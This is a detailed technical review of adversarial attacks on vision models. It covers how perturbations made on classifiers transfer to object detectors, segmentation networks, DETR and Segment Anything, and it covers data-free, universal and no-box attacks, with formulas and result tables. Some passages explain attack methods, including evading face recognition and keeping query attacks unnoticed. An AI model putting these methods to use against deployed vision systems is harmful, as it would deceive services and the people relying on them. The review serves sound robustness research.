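Perturbations made on classifiers break object detectors and segmentation networks when the target is convolutional and the perturbation is large. At a perturbation budget of 16, generators that Nakka and Salzmann trained against ImageNet classifiers cut the average mAP of four detectors from 62.7 to about 10. Some early studies found much weaker effects or none, probably in large part because their perturbations were far smaller. There is less evidence about newer designs. Transformer-based detectors seem to withstand perturbations made on other networks, and attacks on promptable segmentation models such as Segment Anything are usually made on a model from the same family.

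### Where the classifier sits

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and a segmentation network outputs a class for every pixel. Both usually reuse a classifier's backbone.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, runs its backbone over the image, proposes several hundred regions that might contain an object, classifies each region and discards near-duplicate boxes. Mask R-CNN adds a pixel mask for each box. YOLO, SSD and RetinaNet skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes in one pass. Segmentation networks such as FCN and DeepLab turn the backbone's features into a coarse map of class scores, then enlarge the map to the size of the image. In all these designs, an attack that distorts the backbone's features can affect everything computed from them.

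### Transfer between detection and segmentation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated both tasks as many small classifications. Their attack gives every target tₙ (a pixel or a proposed region) a random wrong label l′ₙ in place of the correct label lₙ, then lowers

L = Σₙ [score of lₙ at tₙ − score of l′ₙ at tₙ].

Each step attacks only the targets that the network still labels correctly, and the attack stops when none are left. Detectors propose new regions once the image changes and may classify those correctly, so Xie and colleagues attacked about 3,000 overlapping regions per image instead of the usual 300.

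The table gives mAP for the two detectors and mIoU for the two segmentation networks, on 687 Pascal VOC images.

| Perturbation made on | Detector, ZFNet | Detector, VGG-16 | Segmentation, AlexNet | Segmentation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 |
| Detector, ZFNet | 5.1 | 66.6 | 31.7 | 51.9 |
| Detector, VGG-16 | 55.0 | 7.2 | 34.5 | 43.1 |
| Segmentation, AlexNet | 55.6 | 68.6 | 4.0 | 54.1 |
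| Segmentation, VGG-16 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 4.1 |

Perturbations transferred better between networks with the same backbone than between networks with the same task. Those made for the VGG-16 detector lowered the VGG-16 segmentation network's score by about 12 points, and those made for the segmentation network lowered the detector's score by about as much. Perturbations made for the ZFNet detector lowered the VGG-16 detector's score by only 2 points. Adding together the perturbations from all four networks worked better against a network that wasn't used to make them. The sum lowered the score of a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone from 80.2 to 64.5 mAP, though on only 110 images.

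*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also finds, in tests on six detectors and five segmentation networks, that perturbations transfer between similar architectures regardless of task. It uses this pattern for defence by checking whether the outputs of a detector and a segmentation network agree on an image. When a perturbation misleads both networks, they tend to make different mistakes, so successful transfer can make the attack easier to notice.

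None of these perturbations came from an image classifier. Xie and colleagues trained both the surrogate and target models on Pascal VOC, so their results are about cross-task transfer within one domain.

### A study that saw no effect

In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) used three attacks to make adversarial images on the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, then passed the images to Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN. The boxes and masks showed no visible change.

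The researchers attributed the perturbations' failure against detectors to cropping and rescaling. One of their images made ResNet-50 label a golden retriever as a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence. Removing one row of pixels cut that confidence to 50.25%, and trimming the image to 223 by 222 pixels restored the label "golden retriever". They argued that a detector in effect crops each object before classifying it, which destroys the perturbation.

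This explanation doesn't fit the detectors well. Faster R-CNN crops regions from its feature map after the backbone has processed the whole image, and RetinaNet doesn't crop regions at all. Enlarging the whole image before it reaches the backbone is a more plausible cause.

The attacks were also weak. The tennis-ball image failed against VGG-16, an ordinary classifier trained on the same classes, so its failure against detectors is little evidence about detection. Two of the three attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, look for the smallest change that flips the surrogate's prediction. For the third, the gradient-sign method, Gurbaxani and Mishra set ε to 0.3 without giving the pixel scale. That change would be very visible if pixels run from 0 to 1 (about 77 out of 255), but less than one step if they run from 0 to 255. Their evidence also consists of a few example pictures, in which a drop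 of several points in mAP could easily go unnoticed.

### Stripes made on a segmentation network

In *Regional Homogeneity*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2019) got a large effect with a universal perturbation. They had noticed that perturbations computed on hardened classifiers look coarser and more regular than those from ordinary ones. To imitate this, they passed the surrogate's gradient through a very small trainable module that ties together all the pixels in a region, by default a single column of the image. The module has too few parameters to adapt to individual images, so after training on thousands of them it produces almost the same striped pattern for every image. Feeding it zeros instead of a gradient makes the pattern identical for all images.

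Li and colleagues tested cross-task transfer by making the perturbation on a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network with an Xception-65 backbone and using it to attack a Faster R-CNN detector with a VGG-16 backbone. The detector scored 69.2 mAP on clean images.

| Attack on the segmentation network | Detector's mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2 |
| Single gradient step | 43.1 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 41.6 |
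| Momentum and input diversity | 36.2 |
| Striped universal perturbation | 31.6 |

Stripes of any kind may cause much of the damage. In a separate test on a hardened ImageNet classifier, Li and colleagues gave each column a random value of plus or minus 16. These random stripes raised the error rate by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 24.6 for the trained stripes and 6.9 to 10.8 for the three image-specific attacks. There is no random-stripe baseline for the detector, so the trained pattern's lead of 4.6 mAP over the next-best attack could come from its shape rather than from anything the module learned.

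### How large the perturbations were

In Li and colleagues' tests, a single gradient step lowered the detector's score by 26 points, even though the surrogate had a different backbone. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the score fell by only a few points when the backbones differed. The size of the perturbation can explain much of the gap between these results.

Xie and colleagues measured size as

p = √(average over pixels of ‖r‖²),

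where r is the change to a pixel's three colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Their perturbations had p between 0.0015 and 0.0030. Dividing by √3 and multiplying by 255 gives a typical change of 0.2 to 0.4 per colour value on the usual scale. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round many of these changes to zero. A gradient-sign step with a budget of 16, Li and colleagues' default, changes nearly every value by 16 and has a p of about 0.11, which is 36 to 72 times as large.

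Xie and colleagues' attack stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies every target. This keeps the perturbation almost invisible, but it may be too weak to fool a network that responds differently.

The damage from Xie and colleagues' small perturbations came from their pattern rather than their size. When the perturbation's rows and columns were shuffled, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, the VGG-16 detector still scored 68.7 mAP, compared with 69.1 on clean images. The pattern's role is less certain at a budget of 16, since Gaussian noise of that size alone changed 23% to 34% of ImageNet classifiers' labels in Naseer and colleagues' tests.

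### Dispersion reduction against seven networks

Lu and colleagues ran the most detailed test with classifiers as surrogates. They made perturbations on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 with a budget of 16, using dispersion reduction, which makes a middle layer's features more uniform. They tested these on five detectors and, according to the text, three segmentation networks, although the results cover only two of the three. On COCO and Pascal VOC images, dispersion reduction lowered the detectors' score to 12.8 mAP, compared with 16.7 for the strongest competing attack, and the segmentation networks' score to 20.0 mIoU, compared with 25.9.

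Both comparisons overstate the new attack's advantage. The rivals' averages combine runs of 20 small steps with runs of 100 larger ones, while dispersion reduction always used the stronger setting. When only the stronger runs are counted, the attacked models average 14.7 mAP and 23.3 mIoU under the best rival, which cuts dispersion reduction's lead from 3.9 to about 2 points for detection and from 5.9 to 3.3 for segmentation. According to the paper's introduction, detectors' mAP is also 52% lower under dispersion reduction than under the best rival, but the published averages give a difference of 23% on COCO and VOC and 34% on ImageNet.

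Lu and colleagues don't give clean scores for COCO or VOC, so the size of the damage is uncertain. The detectors' usual published scores aren't a fair substitute, because the attack produced images of only 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels, in which small objects are hard to find even without a perturbation. Assuming that no attack improved detection, the clean score is at least as high as the highest score under any attack. The first row of the table gives that highest score, taken across all surrogates, budgets and versions of the attack. The other rows use VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. All figures are mAP on COCO.

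| Attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (at least) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| PGD, 20 steps of 1 | 33.5 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| PGD, 100 steps of 4 | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Momentum, 100 steps of 4 | 19.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Dispersion reduction, 20 steps of 1 | 21.2 | 5.9 | not given | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Dispersion reduction, 100 steps of 4 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

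On ImageNet photographs, dispersion reduction with VGG-16 lowered YOLOv3's score to 17.0 out of 100 and the other four detectors' scores to between 1.2 and 4.1. The scores measure how well each detector's output matches its own output on the clean images.

These results also weaken Gurbaxani and Mishra's explanation. Lu and colleagues appear to have used the standard PyTorch version of Faster R-CNN, which enlarges a 224-pixel image before processing it, and the perturbation evidently survived the enlargement.

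### More steps or a better objective?

Giving plain PGD more and larger steps lowered YOLOv3's mAP under attack from 33.5 to 21.6. Switching from that stronger PGD to dispersion reduction lowered it by less than 2 points more, and a momentum attack with the same steps lowered it slightly further than either. Averaged over all five detectors, three surrogates and two datasets, the stronger setting lowered mAP under PGD by 10.8 points, from 31.5 to 20.7, and changing the objective to dispersion reduction lowered it by another 7.9.

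The larger steps probably also produce a larger perturbation. A pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit of 16 after four steps of size 4 or sixteen steps of size 1, so the larger steps likely leave more pixels near the limit. Lu and colleagues saw no sign that longer runs fit the surrogate too closely to work on detectors, even with 500 steps.

Dispersion reduction has a clearer advantage when the attacker can take only a few steps. With 20 steps of size 1, Lu and colleagues lowered YOLOv3's score to 21.2, about the same as PGD did with 100 larger steps. On RetinaNet and the two R-CNN detectors, the same 20 steps did more damage than PGD's 100. The new objective therefore helps, but the number and size of the steps account for a large part of the headline results.

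At a budget of 8, the damage was much smaller. With the same surrogate and 20 small steps, YOLOv3 scored 31.5 mAP instead of 21.2, and DeepLabv3 scored 34.4 mIoU instead of 20.8. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, plain PGD hurt YOLOv3 slightly more than dispersion reduction did.

When Lu and colleagues flattened only the highest 20% of the feature map's values, YOLOv3 still scored 44.6 mAP, so suppressing the most active features isn't enough. When they confined the perturbation to a box half as high and half as wide as the image, placed over the strongest activations, YOLOv3 scored 21.6, almost as low as when they perturbed the whole image. An attacker may need to change only a quarter of the image, presumably the part with the main object.

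### Why YOLOv3 held up better

YOLOv3 kept several times as much mAP as the three detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. Part of this difference comes from its higher clean score on COCO, which was at least 47.5. But YOLOv3 also kept far more on ImageNet, where each detector is scored against its own clean output and so starts from 100.

The scores don't support the idea that the ResNet detectors were damaged more than YOLOv3, which has a DarkNet-53 backbone, because ResNet-152 was among the surrogates. Dispersion reduction left Faster R-CNN at 2.3 mAP with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at 2.5 with VGG-16, which is from a different family. PGD did more damage with VGG-16 (4.9 mAP) than with ResNet-152 (8.2). SSD also did badly, and its MobileNet backbone belongs to neither family.

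Something else about YOLOv3 must have protected it, possibly its training or the way its software prepares images. Lu and colleagues changed the backbone, the detector design and the software together, so their tests can't show the cause. Combining all three surrogates hardly helped, lowering YOLOv3's score only from 19.8 to 19.2.

### Generators against one detector with four backbones

Nakka and Salzmann's test is easier to interpret because it keeps the detector design fixed and includes scores on clean images. They trained SSD on Pascal VOC with four backbones. Clean mAP was 68.1 with VGG-16, 66.1 with ResNet-50, 61.1 with EfficientNet and 55.4 with MobileNet-v3. They attacked these detectors using generators trained against five ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 16. The table averages mAP over all surrogate classifiers and detector backbones, and the clean average is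 62.7.

| Generator's training images | GAP | Relativistic loss | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 14.5 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Paintings | 21.2 | 19.8 | 10.5 |
| Comics | 22.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 |

Even the two label-based losses removed about two thirds or more of the detectors' mAP, so an attack on detectors doesn't strictly need a feature loss. The feature loss is stronger, though, and depends much less on the training images. Training on comics instead of photographs weakened the label-based generators by about 7 points and the feature-based ones by less than 1.

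The attack worked even when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's backbone. With ImageNet photographs and the feature loss, a VGG-16 surrogate reduced the VGG-16 version of SSD to 8.3 mAP, while a DenseNet-121 surrogate reduced it further, to 4.7. Xie and colleagues found that transfer largely depends on a shared architecture, but this seems to hold for tiny perturbations and not for large ones built to disrupt common features.

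This is a cross-task test, and by the usual definition also a strict cross-domain one, since the attacker needs no VOC images. But the domains are close. ImageNet has many dogs, cars and buses, and the detectors' backbones may have started from ImageNet weights, which could explain some of the transfer. The test also lacks a noise baseline. Noise could account for part of the fall from 62.7 to 10, though it would have to be remarkably destructive to account for all of it.

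### Transformer detectors

DETR and its descendants pass the backbone's features through a transformer, which predicts a set of boxes directly. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) compares attacks computed on DETR itself with attacks computed on a substitute model. The substitute attacks did little damage to DETR, consistent with earlier evidence that adversarial images made on convolutional detectors transfer poorly to it. The paper's own attack, computed directly on DETR, reduced its mAP from 42.1 to 0.97. DETR therefore resists perturbations made on other models but is easy to break for an attacker who has the model itself. However, the attacks also differ in perturbation budget and number of steps, which may account for some of the gap.

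The DETR in this test has a ResNet-50 backbone, the same kind that failed badly inside Faster R-CNN. If the result holds up, a familiar backbone doesn't guarantee transfer, and later layers also matter. Running Lu and colleagues' or Nakka and Salzmann's perturbations on DETR at a budget of 16 would test this directly.

Transfer in the other direction, from transformers to convolutional networks, may be easier. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests printed patches against pedestrian detectors. Patches made on a transformer detector succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against the transformer. From YOLO to Faster R-CNN, the rate was only 4% to 30%, which shows that convolutional detectors can also differ too much for patches to transfer well. These rates don't carry over to perturbations with a fixed budget, because a patch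 can change its small area without limit.

*Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studies the transfer of attacks between CLIP and detection and segmentation models built on it, at a perturbation budget of 8. By design, CLIP and each of these models have the same backbone architecture, which isolates the effect of changing the task but also favours the attacker.

### Segment Anything and its successors

Segment Anything (SAM) returns a mask for an object that the user marks with a click or a box, without assigning the object a class. An image encoder processes the picture, a prompt encoder processes the click or box, and a small decoder combines them. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) explains that early attacks used the whole model and needed to know where the user would click. Later attacks push the image encoder's output away from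 its clean value, much like the feature attacks on classifiers, so they work without knowing the prompt. The paper adds that researchers had barely checked whether such perturbations also mislead other models built on SAM's encoder.

More recent attacks are very effective against the model used to create them. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) trains a universal perturbation on the SA-CO dataset and lowers image mIoU on that dataset from 78.42% to 3.96%. The perturbation also works on other datasets and, to some extent, on other segmentation models. It reduces performance more with text prompts than with clicks or boxes.

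Most of the transfer in this line of work is between closely related models. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) transfers a perturbation from SAM3 to SAM3.1, which has the same interface and predicts masks in a similar way. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026) reports transfer among five video trackers, but all five use the same large version of SAM2.1. Its tests across four sizes of SAM2.1 are more informative, though they also stay within one model family. An attacker who has only an ImageNet classifier faces a harder problem than any of these.

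The SAM3 perturbation also transfers from images to video. SAM3 uses information from earlier frames to follow an object, so altering one frame can worsen the masks in later, clean frames. Altering only the first frame lowered the average precision of the masks in later frames by 4.0 points. After 14 altered frames, the drop on the next clean frame was 10.4 points.

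## How well do attacks work with no images, or with only a handful?

Attacks that use few or no images can work well, but they usually need something from the target's domain. In a "data-free" attack, an attacker with a pretrained network and no photographs can compute a single pattern that changes 37% to 92% of that network's own labels at a perturbation budget of 10. In a "no-box" attack, an attacker with about twenty photographs and no pretrained network can lower the average accuracy of ImageNet classifiers from 88% to 31%, but this takes a budget of about 25, well above the usual 8 to 16. Another attack needs neither a network nor training images. It covers the picture with faint circles and is more effective than some trained generators against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft.

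### The original universal perturbation

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) built each pattern v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through the images one at a time, skipping any image for which adding v already changes the network's label. For each remaining image, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes the perturbed image across a class boundary, adds that change to v, and clips v to the budget. It makes several passes, until v changes the labels of enough images.

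At a budget of 10, these patterns changed the predicted labels of between 78% and 94% of validation images on the network they came from, and an average of 52% on five other ImageNet networks. Using only 500 images cut the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 79% to a little over 30%.

### Overloading the layers without an image

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, did without the images. They feed the pattern δ to the network by itself and adjust it until the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible, hoping that the same spurious activity will later drown out the features of a real photograph. The loss is

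L = −log ∏ₖ āₖ(δ) = −Σₖ log āₖ(δ),

where āₖ is the mean activation of layer k. Suppose two layers have mean activations of 100 and 1. Doubling the second would barely change their sum, but it doubles their product, just as doubling the first would. The product therefore stops the attack from concentrating on whichever layer has the largest activations.

The pattern starts as random noise. Many of its pixels soon reach the limit of plus or minus 10, where further steps in the same direction have no effect, so the method halves all the pattern's values every 300 steps. The procedure takes one to two minutes per network, compared with one to four hours for the original algorithm.

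*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) introduced GD-UAP, an improved version of this method. GD-UAP replaces the mean activation with the Euclidean length of each layer's activations, and it halves the pattern's values only when the share of pixels at the maximum allowed change has stopped growing. It decides when to stop by testing the pattern on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset, so this "data-free" method still uses some images.

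### What a mean and a range add

During this optimisation, the network's input is only a faint pattern with values between −10 and 10, whereas a real photograph has values from 0 to 255. Suppose the pattern alone raises a unit's input from 0 to 5, so the unit responds. If a photograph adds −50 to that input, the total is −45, so the unit outputs zero and the pattern has no effect on it.

GD-UAP's "range prior" reduces this mismatch. It adds the pattern to random Gaussian images that have the same mean as the training data and nearly all their values between 0 and 255. The attacker needs to know only that mean and range, which are public for ImageNet.

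The table gives fooling rates (%) on ImageNet at a budget of 10. In every row except the first, the attacker made the pattern on the network under attack. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the "class impressions" method, which changes noise until the network confidently assigns it to a class, then uses the resulting images in place of photographs.

| Method | Images behind the pattern | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
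|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | None | 10.3 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 56.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | not given |
| GD-UAP | None | 58.6 | 45.5 | 40.7 | 29.8 |
| GD-UAP, range prior | Gaussian noise | 71.4 | 63.1 | 64.7 | 37.3 |
| Class impressions | Artificial images | 75.3 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 60.7 |
| GD-UAP, data prior | ImageNet | 83.5 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Original universal perturbation | ImageNet | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
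| Proxy images | COCO | 76.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 |

GD-UAP without the prior is slightly worse than Fast Feature Fool on both VGG networks, so most of its improvement there comes from the prior. The noise baseline is probably too low, because uniform noise uses only half the budget on average. Naseer and colleagues measured 23.6% on VGG-19 using Gaussian noise with the same budget, which is still far below the 64.7% that GD-UAP reaches.

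To see why a pattern computed without images still works on real photographs, Mopuri and colleagues compared VGG-16's activations on photographs with and without the pattern. The relative change grew from layer to layer, and at the input to the last layer it was 87% of the normal activation for the pattern made without a prior and 114% for the one made with the range prior. Patterns that produce strong activations by themselves also tend to change a photograph's features more, although the network's response to the two together isn't simply the sum of its responses to each.

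### Other networks and other labels

GD-UAP patterns with the range prior fool other ImageNet networks 45% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the original universal perturbations. The gap comes mostly from the deeper surrogates. The methods are about equal with the two shallowest, CaffeNet and VGG-F. The GD-UAP pattern made on VGG-F fools ResNet-152 more often (40.7%) than the one made on ResNet-152 itself (37.3%).

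Mopuri and Garg also ran a test that was close to a strict cross-domain test. They took patterns made on ImageNet networks and applied them to the same architectures trained on Places-205, a collection of scenes in 205 categories. The fooling rate changed by 4 to 19 percentage points for Fast Feature Fool and by 19 to 30 for the original method. They presented this smaller change for Fast Feature Fool as evidence that data-free patterns transfer better.

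But the original patterns started from higher fooling rates. If all the changes were drops, as the paper's wording suggests, the original patterns still fooled the Places networks about 63%, 59% and 54% of the time, compared with 62%, 43% and 50% for Fast Feature Fool. The data-free pattern loses less when the domain changes, but it doesn't fool the networks more often.

### Segmentation and depth

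GD-UAP's loss doesn't use labels, so the same procedure works on networks for other tasks. Mopuri and colleagues tested it on four segmentation networks with Pascal VOC images. The table gives mIoU at a perturbation budget of 10.

| Segmentation network | Clean | Uniform noise | GD-UAP, range prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet backbone | 46.2 | 45.7 | 10.4 |
| FCN, VGG-16 backbone | 65.5 | 64.3 | 39.1 |
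| DeepLab, VGG-16 backbone | 62.1 | 61.1 | 35.4 |
| DeepLab, ResNet-101 backbone | 74.9 | 73.4 | 58.7 |

For depth estimation, which predicts the distance to every pixel, they attacked two versions of Monodepth trained on street scenes. Accuracy is usually measured as the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. With a ResNet-50 encoder, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.8% without a prior and to 46.0% with the range prior, while noise left it at 82.7%. With a VGG encoder, the range prior lowered accuracy only from 80.3% to 65.8%.

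Whether real street photographs made the attack stronger than the range prior did depends on the metric. With photographs, the ResNet-50 version kept 70.8% of its pixels within the limit, more than under the range prior, but its squared relative error rose from 1.1 to 10.3, compared with 3.3 under the range prior. The pattern made with photographs disturbed fewer pixels but changed them much more, often by making the network miss a nearby object altogether.

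The *objective* carries over from one task to another, but the attacker computes a new pattern on each segmentation or depth network and then attacks that same network, so these results don't show perturbations transferring across tasks. The paper also reports that mIoU falls further under its patterns made without any prior than under the transferred perturbations of Xie and colleagues. The comparison is unfair, because Xie and colleagues made their perturbations on a different network and changed the pixels far less.

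### Photographs from elsewhere

The original algorithm does badly when its images come from a different dataset than the target's training images. When it had photographs from Places-205 instead of ImageNet, its pattern fooled an ImageNet GoogLeNet only 28% of the time, compared with 71% for GD-UAP. Mopuri and colleagues concluded that attacks which try to change labels need images from the target's training distribution.

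Later work suggests that the problem was the algorithm, not the images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared a network's class scores for a photograph, for a universal pattern, and for the two added together. When the pattern was designed to produce one particular class, the combined image's scores closely followed the pattern's and had almost no correlation with the photograph's. They concluded that the photograph acts like background noise to the pattern, so almost any photographs should work for making the pattern.

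One method repeatedly adds a pattern to a batch of photographs and adjusts it to raise the score of one chosen class until that class leads by a set margin. When the pattern was made with ImageNet photographs, GoogLeNet predicted the chosen class 59.9% of the time. With proxy photographs from COCO, Pascal VOC or Places365, the rate was 58.9% to 60.0%. The Places365 pattern changed GoogLeNet's label to any other class 76.4% of the time, compared with 28% for the original algorithm with similar images. The content of the photographs may not matter much, but some picture-like structure does, since white images and Gaussian noise worked less well.

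Control over the class mostly disappears on other networks. Patterns designed to produce the label "sea lion" changed 35% to 60% of labels on networks from other families but produced "sea lion" less than 2% of the time. The chosen class transferred only between VGG-16 and VGG-19, in 14% of images in one direction and 45% in the other.

### Universal attacks since 2025

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) takes its substitute images from the universal pattern itself. As the pattern develops, it acquires shapes that resemble parts of objects, and the method crops regions from it to train on. Random resizing and similar transformations do little for a pattern computed from noise, but they help when training on these crops. The method transfers better between convolutional ImageNet networks than earlier data-free attacks, and it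 also surpasses attacks that use real images.

In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use images, but they keep changing both the images and the surrogate's weights while they develop the pattern. The pattern then has to work against many slightly different networks, so it can't depend on the quirks of one.

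Other attacks replace the ImageNet surrogate with CLIP, an image-text model. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents universal perturbations made on CLIP that transfer across data, domains, models and tasks at once. This is the broadest claim for any universal attack so far, but like other attacks that use CLIP, it doesn't clearly count as strict cross-domain transfer. Many vision-language models also reuse CLIP's image encoder, so some of the targets may be closely related to the surrogate.

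*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) makes targeted universal patterns with CLIP and also uses them to start attacks that query the target. Against an ImageNet ResNet-50 at a perturbation budget of 16, starting from such a pattern cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed at most 12 queries, which a service's owner would be unlikely to notice.

### Training a surrogate on twenty images

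All of these methods need a pretrained network. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) assumes that the attacker has no such network, can't query the target, and can collect only about twenty labelled images from the target's domain, including the one being attacked.

Ordinary training fails with so little data. Classifiers trained on twenty images to distinguish two ImageNet classes soon memorised those images, and they classified only 64% to 68% of new images correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues instead used an auto-encoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into features and whose decoder turns those features back into an image. An auto-encoder can copy its input without learning what separates the classes, so they gave it harder tasks. One was to restore a rotated image, and another was to restore an image cut into four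 shuffled tiles.

The best task uses prototypes. The attacker picks one image from each class at random, x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾, and trains the network to turn every image into the prototype of its class by minimising

L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽ʸⁱ⁾‖²,

where yᵢ is 0 or 1. If the classes were goldfinches and teapots, every goldfinch would have to come out as the same goldfinch photograph. The encoder can't achieve this without telling the two classes apart, and the decoder's target is a whole picture, which gives far more detailed feedback than a single label. A stronger version has several decoders (20 in the main ImageNet tests), each with its own pair of prototypes. Used as a classifier, it was right on 73% of new images.

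The attack has two stages. Let d₊ be the squared distance from the network's output to the prototype of the correct class, and d₋ the distance to the other prototype. With one prototype of each kind, the loss that the attacker raises is

−log p = log(1 + exp(λ(d₊ − d₋))),

with λ = 1. Raising it makes a goldfinch come out less like the goldfinch prototype and more like the teapot. After 200 gradient-sign steps, the attacker has a guide image x_g. The second stage takes 100 more steps to maximise

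(Enc(x′) − Enc(x)) · (Enc(x_g) − Enc(x)),

which pushes the encoder's features as far as possible in the direction that the first stage found.

### Twenty images against 1.2 million

The table gives average accuracy under attack (%) for eight ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 images. The perturbation budgets are 0.08 and 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, or 20.4 and 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Surrogate | Training images | Budget 20.4 | Budget 25.5 |
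|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| Auto-encoder, copying | 20 | 65.1 | 57.8 |
| Auto-encoder, shuffled tiles | 20 | 54.4 | 46.0 |
| Auto-encoder, rotation | 20 | 53.4 | 45.4 |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes | 20 | 45.7 | 33.9 |
| Auto-encoder, prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 43.1 | 31.3 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 39.2 | 36.3 |

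The best auto-encoder beats the pretrained ResNet-50 as a surrogate on seven of the eight targets at the larger budget, but on only two at the smaller one. When the budget was lowered by a fifth, the auto-encoder lost 12 percentage points and the ResNet only 3, so the auto-encoder would probably fall well behind at the budgets of 8 to 16 that most of the literature uses.

The comparison also favours the auto-encoder, because the ResNet attack used 300 plain gradient steps without the second stage. That stage seems to account for most of the auto-encoder attack's strength. When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage and used a photograph from the other class as the guide, accuracy under attack was 32.5%, only slightly higher than the 31.3% with both stages. A pretrained surrogate would presumably benefit from a feature attack too. The result is still remarkable for twenty images, but it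 doesn't show that the other 1.2 million images are unnecessary.

For face matching, each auto-encoder was trained on ten photographs of two people, a realistic requirement for people who want to hide their own faces. The best version fooled FaceNet, a well-known face model, more effectively than a pretrained surrogate did. Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser identified all the clean faces correctly, but the auto-encoder attack reduced its accuracy to 15.4% at a budget of 25.5 and 33.7% at 20.4. With ArcFace, a face model trained on millions of images, as the surrogate, accuracy fell to 14.3% and 21.9%, so here too the pretrained model's advantage grows as the budget shrinks.

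### Circles from a plotting library

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, dispensed with training altogether. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, so their method (HIT) weakens the photograph's own fine detail and adds foreign detail. The attacker draws twelve concentric circles with matplotlib, a common plotting library, then shrinks the drawing and tiles it in a 6-by-6 grid to make a pattern p. With B standing for a Gaussian blur, the attacked image is

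x′ = clip(B(x) + p − B(p)),

where the clipping keeps each pixel within the budget. B(x) is the photograph without its fine detail, and p − B(p) is the fine detail of the circles.

HIT caused errors on 98.1% of 10,000 ImageNet images at a perturbation budget of 25.5, and on 88.7% at a budget of 16. The ordinary target classifiers had all labelled these images correctly before the attack. The strongest competing attack at a budget of 16 combined momentum, input diversity and a third technique. It caused errors on 88.8% of the images with a ResNet-152 surrogate, but only about 66% with VGG-19 or Inception-v3.

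The paper compares HIT's 98.1% with 68.7% for the twenty-image attack. The 68.7% is 100 minus the published 31.3% accuracy, so it comes from different images and includes mistakes the classifiers made without any attack. Removing those mistakes would lower it, so HIT's lead is probably real.

Most of HIT's effect comes from the circles. Without the initial blurring of the photograph, HIT still succeeded 84.7% of the time at a budget of 16. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the circles with the fine detail of ordinary photographs, success fell to between 26% and 39%. Three quarters of ResNet-152's errors were "shower curtain", and ImageNet's shower curtains often have repeating circles. HIT thus creates a "sink class" much as universal perturbations do, but without using a gradient.

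Zhang and colleagues chose the shape, number and size of the circles by testing them on the target classifiers, which weakens the ImageNet result. The test on birds, cars and aircraft has less of this problem because they kept those settings and only scaled the tiles to the larger images. The table gives average success rates (%) at a budget of 10 for attacks with two ImageNet surrogates.

| Attack | VGG-19 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
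|---|---|---|
| Dispersion reduction | 5.64 | 8.37 |
| Feature distance (Naseer and colleagues) | 25.55 | 26.83 |
| Relativistic generator | 29.90 | 36.96 |
| BIA | 35.50 | 48.05 |
| HIT, no surrogate | 38.85 | 38.85 |

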